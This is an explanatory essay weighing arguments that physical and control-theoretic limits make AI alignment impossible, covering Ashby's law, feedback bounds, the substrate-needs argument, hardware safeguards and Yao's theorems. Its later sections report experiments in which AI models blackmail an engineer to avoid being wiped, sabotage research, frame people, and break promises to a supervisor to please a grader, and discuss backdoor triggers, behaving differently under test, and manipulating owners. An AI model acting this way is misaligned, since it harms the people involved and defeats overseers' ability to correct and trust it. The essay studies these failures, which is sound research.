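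*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a generator that sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings from it. The paper proves that allowing a higher error rate makes more collections of languages learnable. For some collections, though, an adversary can prevent a given generator from ever producing a correct string. These results assume unlimited time, so the obstacle is that the examples don't determine the language. A bigger machine wouldn't remove that obstacle, just as it couldn't identify the right goal when ratings fit more than one.

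### When a single mistake is the harm

These limits affect a system's capability and reliability, not its goals. In some jobs, though, people want to prevent even a single mistake.

If an AI system controls the gates of a dam, its owners want it never to flood the town below. A system that shared this aim would have to account for its own error rate, by asking for a second check before it opened a gate or by refusing to act on a calculation it couldn't confirm. A system that ignored its known error rate would arguably be misaligned, because pursuing the goal well includes being reliable.

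Hardware designers can use similar caution. Suppose two copies of a controller each make an error in one operation in a million, independently of each other. If the controller acts only when they agree, it acts wrongly at most once in 10¹² operations and stops about twice in a million. Stopping suits a dam, where the gates can usually stay as they are while someone investigates, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers need a third copy to break ties.

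A small error can also change the objective. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. A computer stores a number's sign in a single bit, so a hardware fault could in principle cause the same reversal. Storing three copies of that bit and using the majority value would guard against such a fault and take little extra memory. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This wouldn't have helped in 2019, because the mistake was in the code and all three copies would have had the wrong sign.

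## Controlling a world larger than the controller

A machine that stores its objective perfectly can still fail to follow it, because the world contains far more than any machine can sense or respond to, and the machine itself changes as it learns and replaces worn parts. Some writers conclude that no AI system could keep following a correct objective for long. They draw on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, which sets a precise limit on what a finite controller can do.

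### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, presented the limit as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player picks a row of a table, which represents a disturbance. The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column, which represents a response. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

Suppose a room would stay at 20°C if the weather had no effect on it. The weather cools the room by up to 10 degrees, and a heater can be off, on low (warming it by 4 degrees) or on high (warming it by 8 degrees).

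| Cooling by the weather | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | **20°** | 24° | 28° |
| 2° | **18°** | 22° | 26° |
| 4° | 16° | **20°** | 24° |
| 6° | 14° | **18°** | 22° |
| 8° | 12° | 16° | **20°** |
| 10° | 10° | 14° | **18°** |

The best choices, in bold, still leave two different temperatures. No column contains the same temperature twice, so the regulator has to switch columns every time the weather changes if it wants the same result. After three rows it has used every column and must accept a new outcome. With r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain, which here is 6/3 = 2. Ashby called the number of possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in bits:

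V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

For the heater, that is 2.58 − 1.58 = 1 bit.

This is a fact about tables, so no new device or material could overturn it. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it a limited tautology rather than a general law, and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers miss options.

One such option is to change the table. Suppose better insulation lets the six kinds of weather cool the room by only 0, 0, 4, 4, 8 and 8 degrees. The same three settings now keep it at exactly 20°C. Ashby's fuller formula subtracts a term K for variety that the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help, and the insulation makes K equal to 1 bit. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that people often leave out K and wrongly claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances.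 A bacterium, for example, can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

The owner could also decide that anything from 18 to 20°C is comfortable. The heater then succeeds in all six kinds of weather without any insulation.

### The information a controller needs

Ashby's regulator sees each disturbance before it responds, but a real controller has to gather that information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much the information can help. Open-loop control acts without observing the system, like a heater on a timer. Closed-loop control, or feedback, observes first. If X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller, the reductions in entropy that the two kinds of control can achieve obey

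ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Each bit the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without looking.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, which is one bit of entropy. The controller has to get it down and can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller doesn't look, flipping the switch leaves it just as uncertain, so entropy doesn't fall. If the controller looks, it gains one bit of information, flips the switch only when it is up, and removes the one bit of entropy. A sensor that is right three-quarters of the time supplies 0.19 bits. A controller that acts on its readings leaves the switch down 75% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.81 bits, so the reduction equals the 0.19 bits the sensor supplied.

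Some actions need no information. A spring that always pushes the switch down removes the full bit without a sensor. This erases the old position, so it gives off heat, as Landauer's limit requires.

Touchette and Lloyd also apply the result to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow rapidly. If a difference grows by an average factor of 2^λ at each step, a controller needs at least λ bits of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. When errors double every second, the minimum is one bit per second. A controller that keeps measuring and correcting doesn't need to predict the system far ahead, which would be impossible.

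*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with later extending the bound to more general costs, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes similar limits on how steadily living cells can hold their numbers of molecules. But the original bound covers a single round of observation and action. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves to future work controllers that remember and learn, and systems with many interacting parts, all features that an advanced AI system would have.

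The bound also applies regardless of the controller's goal. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as a prerequisite for control, and a controller that always left the switch up when its owner wanted it down would remove just as much entropy as one that always left it down. On its own, the result limits capability. It would limit alignment only if staying aligned took more control than any system could have.

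### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, believes that it does. Remmelt Ellen, who credits the technical reasoning to Landry, presents the case in *The Control Problem*. Ellen argues that every method of alignment has to work as a control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, models them, simulates the effects of its actions, compares those effects with its values and makes corrections. Any general limit on control therefore limits alignment too. The argument then runs as follows:

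1. A self-sufficient AI system would make its own replacement parts and keep learning new code, so its components would constantly change.
2. Those components would affect their surroundings in countless ways. The system's control signals would be a "tiny, tiny subset" of all the physical signals involved, and each stage of the control loop would miss something.
3. Some of the effects it missed would help the components that caused them to last longer or multiply. These components would become more common, as in natural selection, even though nobody had planned it.
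4. Electronic hardware and the factories that make it need conditions that are deadly to people, such as extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals.
5. The components would gradually change the Earth to suit themselves, and humans would die out, whatever values the system started with.

Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence and reports Landry's estimate that it would take less than 500 years. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, describes any form of external alignment as strictly impossible in the long term. Ellen says more intelligence wouldn't help because it requires more components, which can interact in more ways.

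Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into nine claims. The fifth is that preserving an AI system's values takes more control than any system could have. Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and says that proving this claim is beyond the scope of the post. A reader who asked for a link to the proof got a request for patience and a link to another summary. People on both sides of the discussion agree that the argument depends on this claim.

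### Whether every deviation has to be tracked

Step 2 compares the signals a system can control with all signals. Successful controllers ignore nearly all signals, so a system's inability to control most of them is not alarming.

Ashby gives the example of a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits per second. The sea contains far more variety, but most of it cancels out or has no effect on the ship's course. A thermostat leaves out even more. It responds to a single number, the temperature, whichever of thousands of possible causes changed it, such as somebody opening a window or the sun going in.

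Ashby argued that a system is hard to control when its disturbances are varied, not merely when it is large. This variety is often lower than it looks because disturbances follow patterns. Over a year, a heated water bath might undergo 400 disturbances, each a draught, some sunshine or a cold object. Specifying one of the 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences takes about 634 bits, but the bath needs only three responses, which it can reuse.

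Organisms and institutions also arrange their surroundings so that less can go wrong. People live in houses, pave roads and standardize electrical plugs. Organisms and institutions divide up the work of control too. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove before the brain has processed what happened, and a town's waterworks can fix a leak without knowing about leaks elsewhere. If a company opens a thousand warehouses and gives each its own controller, its capacity for control grows with the number of things it has to control.

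Landry and Ellen's defenders answer that nobody can know in advance which details matter. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one of them cites the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in 2024, even though the manufacturer and the regulator both had procedures to prevent such failures. Control usually works, this defender says, but not in "every circumstance, every time". More layers of checks don't help if they all overlook the same thing.

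This is the best part of the argument, since Ashby's law doesn't tell an engineer which disturbances are safe to ignore. But the engineer lacks knowledge, and a bigger controller wouldn't automatically have it. One missed detail also rarely destroys everything. The Boeing crew landed safely, and American regulators grounded 171 similar aircraft until engineers had inspected them. The argument works only if at least one deviation stays hidden until it is too late to correct.

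Petillo suggests that small errors could grow too fast to correct. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, whereas tiny errors in a forecast of three bodies orbiting one another grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, Petillo argues, an AI system can't foresee the effects of its actions. But Touchette and Lloyd's result shows that a controller can manage an unstable system without long forecasts if it measures often enough and can act in time. For example, small engine burns every few weeks keep the James Webb Space Telescope in an unstable orbit under the pull of the Sun and the Earth.

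### Variants that escape the checks

Natural selection could keep a deviation hidden. Ellen argues in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that checks remove only the harmful variants they can detect, so the undetectable ones can spread.

Errors in copying stored code are easy to catch. A commenter under that post suggests using checksums (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file does) and large numbers of copies that inspect one another. A 256-bit checksum misses a random change with probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷, so even if a system made a trillion faulty copies every second for ten billion years, the checksums would almost certainly catch them all. Ellen replies that these methods don't extend to higher levels, such as a neural network's false statements or the interactions between automated factories. The objection is fair because a checksum can show that the system's stated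 goals are unchanged, but not whether a skill it learned yesterday serves them.

At these higher levels, though, imperfect checks are enough if they remove variants faster than the variants multiply. Suppose one variant makes 5% more copies than its rivals in each generation, and checks remove 10% of those copies. While the variant is rare, each generation multiplies its share of the population by about 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, so after 100 generations it has less than half a per cent of its original share. It would spread only if the checks caught fewer than about one copy in twenty.

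Some variants might manage that. Petillo compares them to the cancers that the human immune system fails to suppress. But to kill everyone, they would have to change something people depend on, such as air, water or food, and people can monitor these without knowing which component caused the change. Ellen accepts that a system could control temperature and pressure but thinks that countless subtler conditions would escape its control. Slow poisons are a real danger, as leaded petrol was for decades, but they only make a disaster possible, whereas Landry and Ellen claim it is certain. A system could also limit how quickly it changed itself so that its checks could keep up, though this would make it somewhat less capable.

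### Human control without AI

If the fifth claim in Petillo's list covered systems of every type, it would cover human civilization too. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second per person, 8 billion people can together act on about 8 × 10¹⁰ bits per second. A single litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, so people control a negligible share of what happens on Earth. Ashby also applied the law to dictators, saying that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power".

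People have therefore always lived with partial control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Besides enough variety, this requires the ability to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and subsystems with compatible goals. Somebody can lose control of a minor matter while keeping control of more important ones. On this definition, people could lose control long before AI became superintelligent, and could have lost it before AI existed.

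Protecting the ozone layer is a good example of partial control that was enough. When manufacturers introduced CFCs, the chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, nobody foresaw that they would damage the layer. Scientists discovered the danger decades later, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict the chemicals, without having to track every molecule in the atmosphere.

Petillo answers that humans have a reason to correct such mistakes, while an AI system would not. People depend on the living world, so they suffer when they damage it, but electronic hardware could keep running without it. The difference is real, but it concerns what a system has reason to protect, not how much information it can process. A system that cared about people would treat harm to them as an error even if its own hardware was unaffected.

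The two sides dispute whether it would go on caring. A critic in the comments on *The Control Problem* argues that it could, citing India's Hindu majority, which has refrained from eating cattle for many generations. A defender objects that comparisons with human society don't apply to self-sufficient machines. The critic concludes that the argument shows at best that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not in principle. Even that seems too generous to the argument without a proof of the fifth claim, but the argument gives a reason to test whether a system's values last as its parts change.

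People who direct a fast AI system could run short of variety much sooner. *Requisite Variety* imagines a completely honest system that asks a human team about every decision it is unsure of. As the system grows, the questions may arrive faster than anyone can think. Yao's imagined system, which makes 1,000 decisions per second, would have this problem. If those decisions were yes-or-no and the system could predict people's answers with 99.99% accuracy, only about 1.5 bits per second would remain uncertain, but somebody would still have to find the one wrong prediction in 10,000. The post notes that people need satisfactory outcomes, not control of every detail, and that one finite description of what they want might be enough.

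### Physical limits as safeguards

Physical and mathematical limits also restrict what a dangerous system can do. Intelligence does not help anyone guess the results of coin tosses. If a lock accepts one guess per second and its owner chose the code by tossing a coin 40 times, an AI system would need about 17,000 years to try half the codes.

The ultimate limits on computation are far too high to protect anyone, since Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would outperform every computer on Earth. Useful safeguards are much lower physical limits that engineers build. Young, whose theorem about incomplete specifications came up earlier, proposes hardware that restricts a robot's speed, force and reach whatever its software does, and describes this as adding a physical "can't" to the software's "should". A circuit breaker similarly trips when the current gets too high, whatever the software outputs.

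For example, a robot arm with a 5-kilogram moving mass has 10 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, but only 0.16 joules at a quarter of a metre per second. If the motor can't exceed the lower speed, a fault or a bad goal in the software can't make the arm hit anyone harder. Young also asks whether such limits could make verification easier, because a robot that can do less leaves fewer possibilities to check. The proposal is still conceptual, and one of its next steps would be to work out which safety limits in existing robots are physically verifiable and which depend on software.

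A limit on energy also limits computation. At 10¹² operations per joule, a machine with a one-kilowatt supply can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a job of 10²⁶ operations would take about 3,000 years. But if hardware keeps becoming 40% more efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI found, a new machine a decade from now will do about 29 times as much with the same supply, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

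Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that computation endangers people only when it leads to harmful actions, so they would put a barrier between the computation and the action. Precise models of physical, digital and social systems would define which actions are allowed. As in proof-carrying code, an AI system would have to prove that each action it recommended was allowed. The barrier would hold against even a very intelligent system because no system can produce a valid proof of a false statement. They call this the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence.

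Some mathematical barriers are firmer than others. If two people encrypt a message with a random key that is as long as the message, and use the key only once, no computer can read it without the key, because every message of that length remains equally possible. Most encryption uses shorter keys and relies on problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved hard, so an AI system might find a faster way to solve them.

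In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. New physics seldom changes predictions about ordinary devices such as fuses, so the more serious risk is that a proof leaves out physics people already know. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flipped some bits. A proof that covered only the software would not have accounted for this interference.

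### Harms that have no physical description

Hardware limits prevent only the harms that engineers can describe in terms such as force, energy, distance or electrical current. A speed limit on a robot arm doesn't stop the system controlling it from lying. A fraudulent message takes almost no energy to send, and it can get people to use their own strength and access on the system's behalf. For example, an AI system that can't guess the code to a lock might persuade the owner to reveal it.

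Tegmark and Omohundro's guardrails could cover some other kinds of harm. A bank's computer can refuse any transfer above £1,000 that doesn't have two valid signatures. But nobody has a comparable definition of manipulation or unfair treatment to use in a proof.

Hardware limits don't change a system's goals either. They make it safer by making it less capable, and sometimes less useful. For example, a robot arm too weak to injure a patient may also be unable to lift one out of bed.

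Ashby's law may do little to hold back a hostile AI system. Such a system would also face a world with more variety than it could handle, but causing damage usually takes less variety than preventing it. In the heater example, the regulator needs all three settings to keep the room between 18 and 20°C, while a saboteur needs only "off" and "high" to keep it outside that range in any weather. An AI system with far too little knowledge to run a country's power grid might still have enough to shut it down. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that AI could make people lose control through disruption alone, without gaining control itself.

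## How far the limits lie from present systems

The ultimate limits on computation are too far beyond present systems to restrain a dangerous AI system. Critics of the physical argument say these limits are also too far away to prevent anyone from aligning one. They add that present failures have other causes, and that some of the impossibility proofs would rule out systems that already exist.

### The nearest limits

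Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, examined which limits on computing are close enough to practice to matter. He reports that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for 150 years under Lloyd's physical limits and for 600 under a similar calculation by Lawrence Krauss. Markov judged both limits too loose to constrain practical computers. The chip industry forecast only another 10 to 20 years of Moore's law, because of technology and cost.

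AI hardware shows the same pattern. If chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, they will close the 8.5 orders of magnitude between them and Landauer's limit in about 58 years. After about 16 years at that rate, they will have used up the two-hundredfold improvement that Ho and colleagues expect from standard chip technology.

Engineers can also get around some of the nearer limits. The 193-nanometre lasers that print chips can't produce features smaller than about 69 nanometres, according to the textbook formula for focusing light. But manufacturers used the same lasers to make the 14-nanometre generation of chips, partly by altering the pattern so that the blurred image came out right.

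Markov judged one limit to be reasonably tight, the one Fisher published in 1988. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in t steps a processor can draw on only about t³ others in three-dimensional space. Each can perform at most t operations, so together they can perform at most about t⁴. A calculation of a trillion operations therefore takes at least about 1,000 steps, however many processors work on it. On a flat chip the minimum is about 10,000. The limit slows every large calculation, whatever its purpose.

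The distance between present systems and the physical limits is a good reply to arguments about storage, since human values appear to need a tiny part of the memory that physics allows. It works poorly against arguments about exponential growth, because a task that needs twice as much computation for each extra variable soon becomes impossible on any hardware. A reply to those arguments has to be that real tasks don't grow in this way.

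Markov also lists specification and validation among the engineering limits on computer systems, and these are much closer to alignment work than the speed of light. But he says that nobody can yet formulate fundamental limits on the effort of developing software, or on the computation needed to recheck it after each change.

### Money and human attention

A shortage of chips, electricity or staff can leave an AI system badly tested, so supporters of the physical argument can correctly answer that finite resources already obstruct alignment. But these shortages depend on budgets, which can change, unlike the laws of physics.

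*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold a year for one set of competition mathematics problems, 24-fold for another mathematics test, and 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of tokens at a fixed level of performance.

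According to the previous sections, showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion tests. If an AI judge can check an answer for one cent, checking all three billion answers costs $30 million. If judging of the same quality gets cheaper at Epoch AI's rate, this will cost about $14,000 in three years. Even at the slowest of the earlier rates, it will cost less than $1 million.

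Better chips explain only a small part of this fall, because their energy efficiency improves just 1.4-fold a year. Developers have also learned to get the same performance from smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading models. Costs can therefore keep falling without chips getting much closer to Landauer's limit. Budgets are growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

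Human attention doesn't get cheaper the way computing does. Paying people $20 an hour to judge the three billion answers, at a minute each, would cost $1 billion today and the same in three years if wages didn't change. As computing gets cheaper, people's time makes up a larger share of the cost of alignment.

AI agents can do some of that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried to improve the model's safety scores without reducing its general ability. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods did better than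 the researchers', and still worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These problems were suitable because people had already built public benchmarks for them. In its summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Where nobody has a good test, the work still needs human judgement. The shortage of attention is real, but its severity depends on how many people do the work, what they have to judge and what tools they have, and no physical constant fixes any of these.

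### Failures that change with training

If a physical limit caused today's alignment failures, new training data for the same model should make little difference, but it made a large difference in experiments at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads in a company's emails that it is about to be wiped and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, the agent could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

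Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The researchers trained it further on different sets of examples:

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas doesn't misbehave | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI reasons more about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
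| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, although they looked much less like the test. At five bits per word, they carry only about 1.4 megabytes of information. If the main problem had been too few bits, the 30 million tokens of good behaviour with little reasoning should have worked better than the advice.

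The content of the examples mattered more. Claude produced the advice data by writing answers and then rewriting them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in the unfamiliar role of an agent, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support, they found that the model misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

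These experiments don't show that misbehaviour can fall to zero. The tests cover a few invented situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out others in which Claude would cause harm. Physical limits could still impose a minimum rate below 1%, but they can't explain the original rate of 22%.

Training can also make a model worse while its size stays the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pursue the approval of their grader, the process that scores their answers. One model was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing a stray note that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

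It is hard to detect this tendency because a model that wants a high score and a model that wants to do the job behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which the grader rewards one coding style while users or the developer prefer the opposite style.
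2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They measured how often each copy used the first style. The difference between the two rates, which they call the grader gap, shows how strongly the model sides with the grader.

The method was tested on models with known tendencies. The gap was 86 percentage points in a model trained to cheat on tests and 33 in the unmodified version.

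They then applied it to saved copies from different stages of training OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives these rates of broken promises, each from about 300 trials:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
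|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later copy was no smaller than the earlier one, so a shortage of memory can't explain the change. Reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what it thought would earn a high score. The figures come from an experimental stage of o3, and the version OpenAI released may behave differently.

### Whether poor generalization is a limit

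Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had different safety training.

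Poor training methods are a more likely cause of the failures than a limit on the model's capacity. The methods in the table above produced failure rates from 15% down to 1% in the same model, and more data of the right kind kept helping. If capacity were the limit, every method should stall at about the same failure rate, and only a bigger model should do better. The evidence is incomplete, because Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two classes of model and have no systematic data on how their methods perform as models grow.

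Poor generalization may also reflect a limit unrelated to physics, since any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. To learn which rule its designers meant, it needed levels with the coin in other places, not more memory.

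A model that pursues approval is harder to correct in this way. If it correctly predicts what the grader wants in each new situation, it gets the same score as an aligned model, so training doesn't favor the aligned one. Developers might need to look inside the model to tell the difference. Lindsey reports that looking inside is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The difficulty grows with the model's abilities, and more computing power would probably make it worse.

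### Searching for a safe network

Yao, whose theorem about storing safety rules came up earlier, also argues that nobody could find a safe network. A network with a million parameters is a point in a space with a million dimensions. A search that tried just two values for each parameter would have to examine

2^1,000,000

networks, a number with about 301,000 digits. Yao compares this with the number of atoms in the universe, which is less than 2²⁶⁶, and calls it a "hard physical barrier".

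The same count would also rule out finding a capable network. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and its developers set them by training rather than by trying networks at random. Training calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the score, then changes all of them in the direction that helps.

A lock with a million two-way switches could take 2^1,000,000 attempts to open if it gives no sign until every switch is right. If a display shows how many switches are right, one pass is enough, because a burglar can flip each switch in turn and keep the change if the number rises. Training gets similar feedback on partial progress.

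Yao could answer that the hints are about capability, and that safe networks are far rarer than capable ones. According to one of Yao's theorems, safe networks take up no volume in the space of parameters, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. In the proof, Yao defines a network as safe if its safety margin is at least ε, and claims that a small change to its parameters can always push the margin below ε. But the proof also has the margin varying continuously with the parameters, so if a network's margin is above ε, all sufficiently similar networks must be safe too, and together they fill a region with some volume.

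A further theorem is meant to extend results about perfect safety to systems that may make a few errors. Its proof assumes that every system within a loose tolerance also meets a strict one, when only the converse is true. For example, 2% of the numbers between 0 and 1 are within 0.01 of 0.5, but only one is exactly 0.5.

Yao's own experiment also conflicts with the claim of zero volume. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (simple rules that add up weighted inputs), 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Random sampling would almost certainly have found none if such policies took up no volume. But the experiment doesn't show that safe language models are easy to find, because linear policies are much simpler than language models and a 1% chance of disaster is far too high for most dangerous jobs.

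Yao adds that a training path, being a thin curve, would almost never hit a very thin set of safe networks. That is true of a curve drawn at random, but training is guided by a score, so whether it reaches safe networks depends on whether improving that score leads to them. A marble rolling in a bowl also follows a thin curve, yet it gets arbitrarily close to a single point at the bottom wherever it starts.

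What Yao calls the Enumeration Paradox has a similar problem. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that teaching a rule safely takes examples covering all its cases, and that nobody can produce those without the list. The same reasoning implies that a network couldn't learn to recognize cats, yet networks routinely learn from incomplete examples. The advice experiment shows this with behaviour too, since training on users' dilemmas improved how the model acted in its own dilemmas. The paradox is a fair warning against expecting perfection from examples, but most of what people want from AI doesn't require it.

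Yao's claim that training for capability works against safety is better supported. For example, training o3 for capability made it more likely to break a promise for a reward. But Yao presents this as a general conflict between broad skills and sharp safety rules, while Højmark and colleagues attribute it to a gap between what graders reward and what developers want. Better grading could narrow that gap.

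### Rare failures and high stakes

The best defence of Yao's approach is that safety requires a lower error rate than capability does. A translation system that mistranslates one sentence in a hundred is still useful, but nobody would accept a dam controller that opened the wrong gate that often. Finding a network that usually works is therefore much easier than finding one that never causes a disaster.

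Average performance can also mislead, because a powerful optimizer seeks out the rare errors in its specification, and more capable systems are better at finding them. Such a system might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards, or change the world so that the tests no longer apply. If one failure could kill everyone, people couldn't learn from it and try again.

The stakes also rise with capability. Yao uses a rule from risk analysis,

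F × N^α ≤ k,

where F is how often an accident happens, N is the number of deaths, and α (at least 1) and k are constants. Suppose people tolerate an accident that kills ten people once a century. With α = 2, they would tolerate one that kills 1,000 only once in a million years.

Yao concludes that the acceptable error rate approaches zero as capability grows without limit, but this holds only if the possible damage also grows without limit. With the same constants, the rule allows an accident that kills all 8 billion people about once every 6 × 10¹⁹ years. That standard is extremely strict, and counting future generations would make it stricter, but the allowed rate is still above zero. The practical question is whether a given rate is achievable.

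Yao suggests that highly capable systems may fail at most once in a billion operations. At 1,000 decisions per second, a billion decisions take a million seconds, so even this rate means a failure every 11.6 days, each of which Yao calls catastrophic.

The average of one failure per 11.6 days holds whether or not the failures are independent, but independence affects how they are spread out. If they are independent, the chance of getting through a year without any is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If every failure instead came from a shared fault that ruined a million decisions at once, the average would be the same, but such an event would happen only about once in 32,000 years. Copies of one AI system are likely to share faults, so their failures will tend to come in clusters. Most years would then have fewer failures than Yao's figure implies, but when failures did occur, many more would happen at once.

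Few individual decisions can cause a catastrophe. A system that makes 1,000 of them per second is probably routing data or adjusting prices, and people can usually reverse a mistake. If only one failure in a thousand does irreparable harm, the interval between irreparable failures is 32 years, compared with 11.6 days between failures of any kind. Designers can lengthen it further by having a separate system check the few decisions that can't be undone. For decisions like launching a weapon, where a single error could be a catastrophe, making 1,000 a second would be a bad design whatever the error rate.

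On the other hand, one in a billion is a lenient standard if every failure is catastrophic. The aviation standard discussed earlier is one failure in a billion hours. To meet it, a system making 1,000 decisions per second could fail only about once in 3.6 × 10¹⁵ decisions.

Yao's complexity results concern the systems that are hardest to verify. High stakes justify worrying about a system's worst input, but they don't show that the system is one of these. The reply to Rice's theorem applies here too, because a developer has to check only one system and can choose a simple one. Markov makes a similar point about the halting problem, since programmers reviewing code and teachers marking exams regularly work out whether particular programs stop. Markov also mentions the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, which takes exponential time on a few inputs but is fast again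 when those inputs are changed slightly.

Yao tries to connect the two kinds of worst case by building a system with a hidden trap, controlled by a secret code that nobody can break. But about half of all inputs set off this trap, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. A trap set off only by one particular phrase would be a serious problem, as the discussion of testing showed, but somebody or something would have to put it there.

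The argument about optimizers also assumes some misalignment from the start. Yao describes systems that look for edge cases while pursuing goals that conflict with human values. A well-aligned system with the same skill would look for dangerous cases to avoid them. Worst-case reasoning therefore makes sense for systems whose goals are in doubt, including every advanced system today, but it can't prove that building a system with good goals is impossible.

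### A ceiling on intelligence

Some critics accept that physics matters but expect it to limit capability first. Landauer's limit restricts how many irreversible steps per second a machine can perform with a fixed energy supply or cooling rate. If intelligence needs such steps, then it is limited too.

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy responds to Walsh, who doubts that machine intelligence will grow without end because the universe has many fundamental limits. Yampolskiy accepts that no future hardware will overcome the physical limits, and suggests that software limits may be even bigger obstacles to a system that keeps improving itself. For example, computers have solved checkers, so no amount of intelligence can improve on the best programs.

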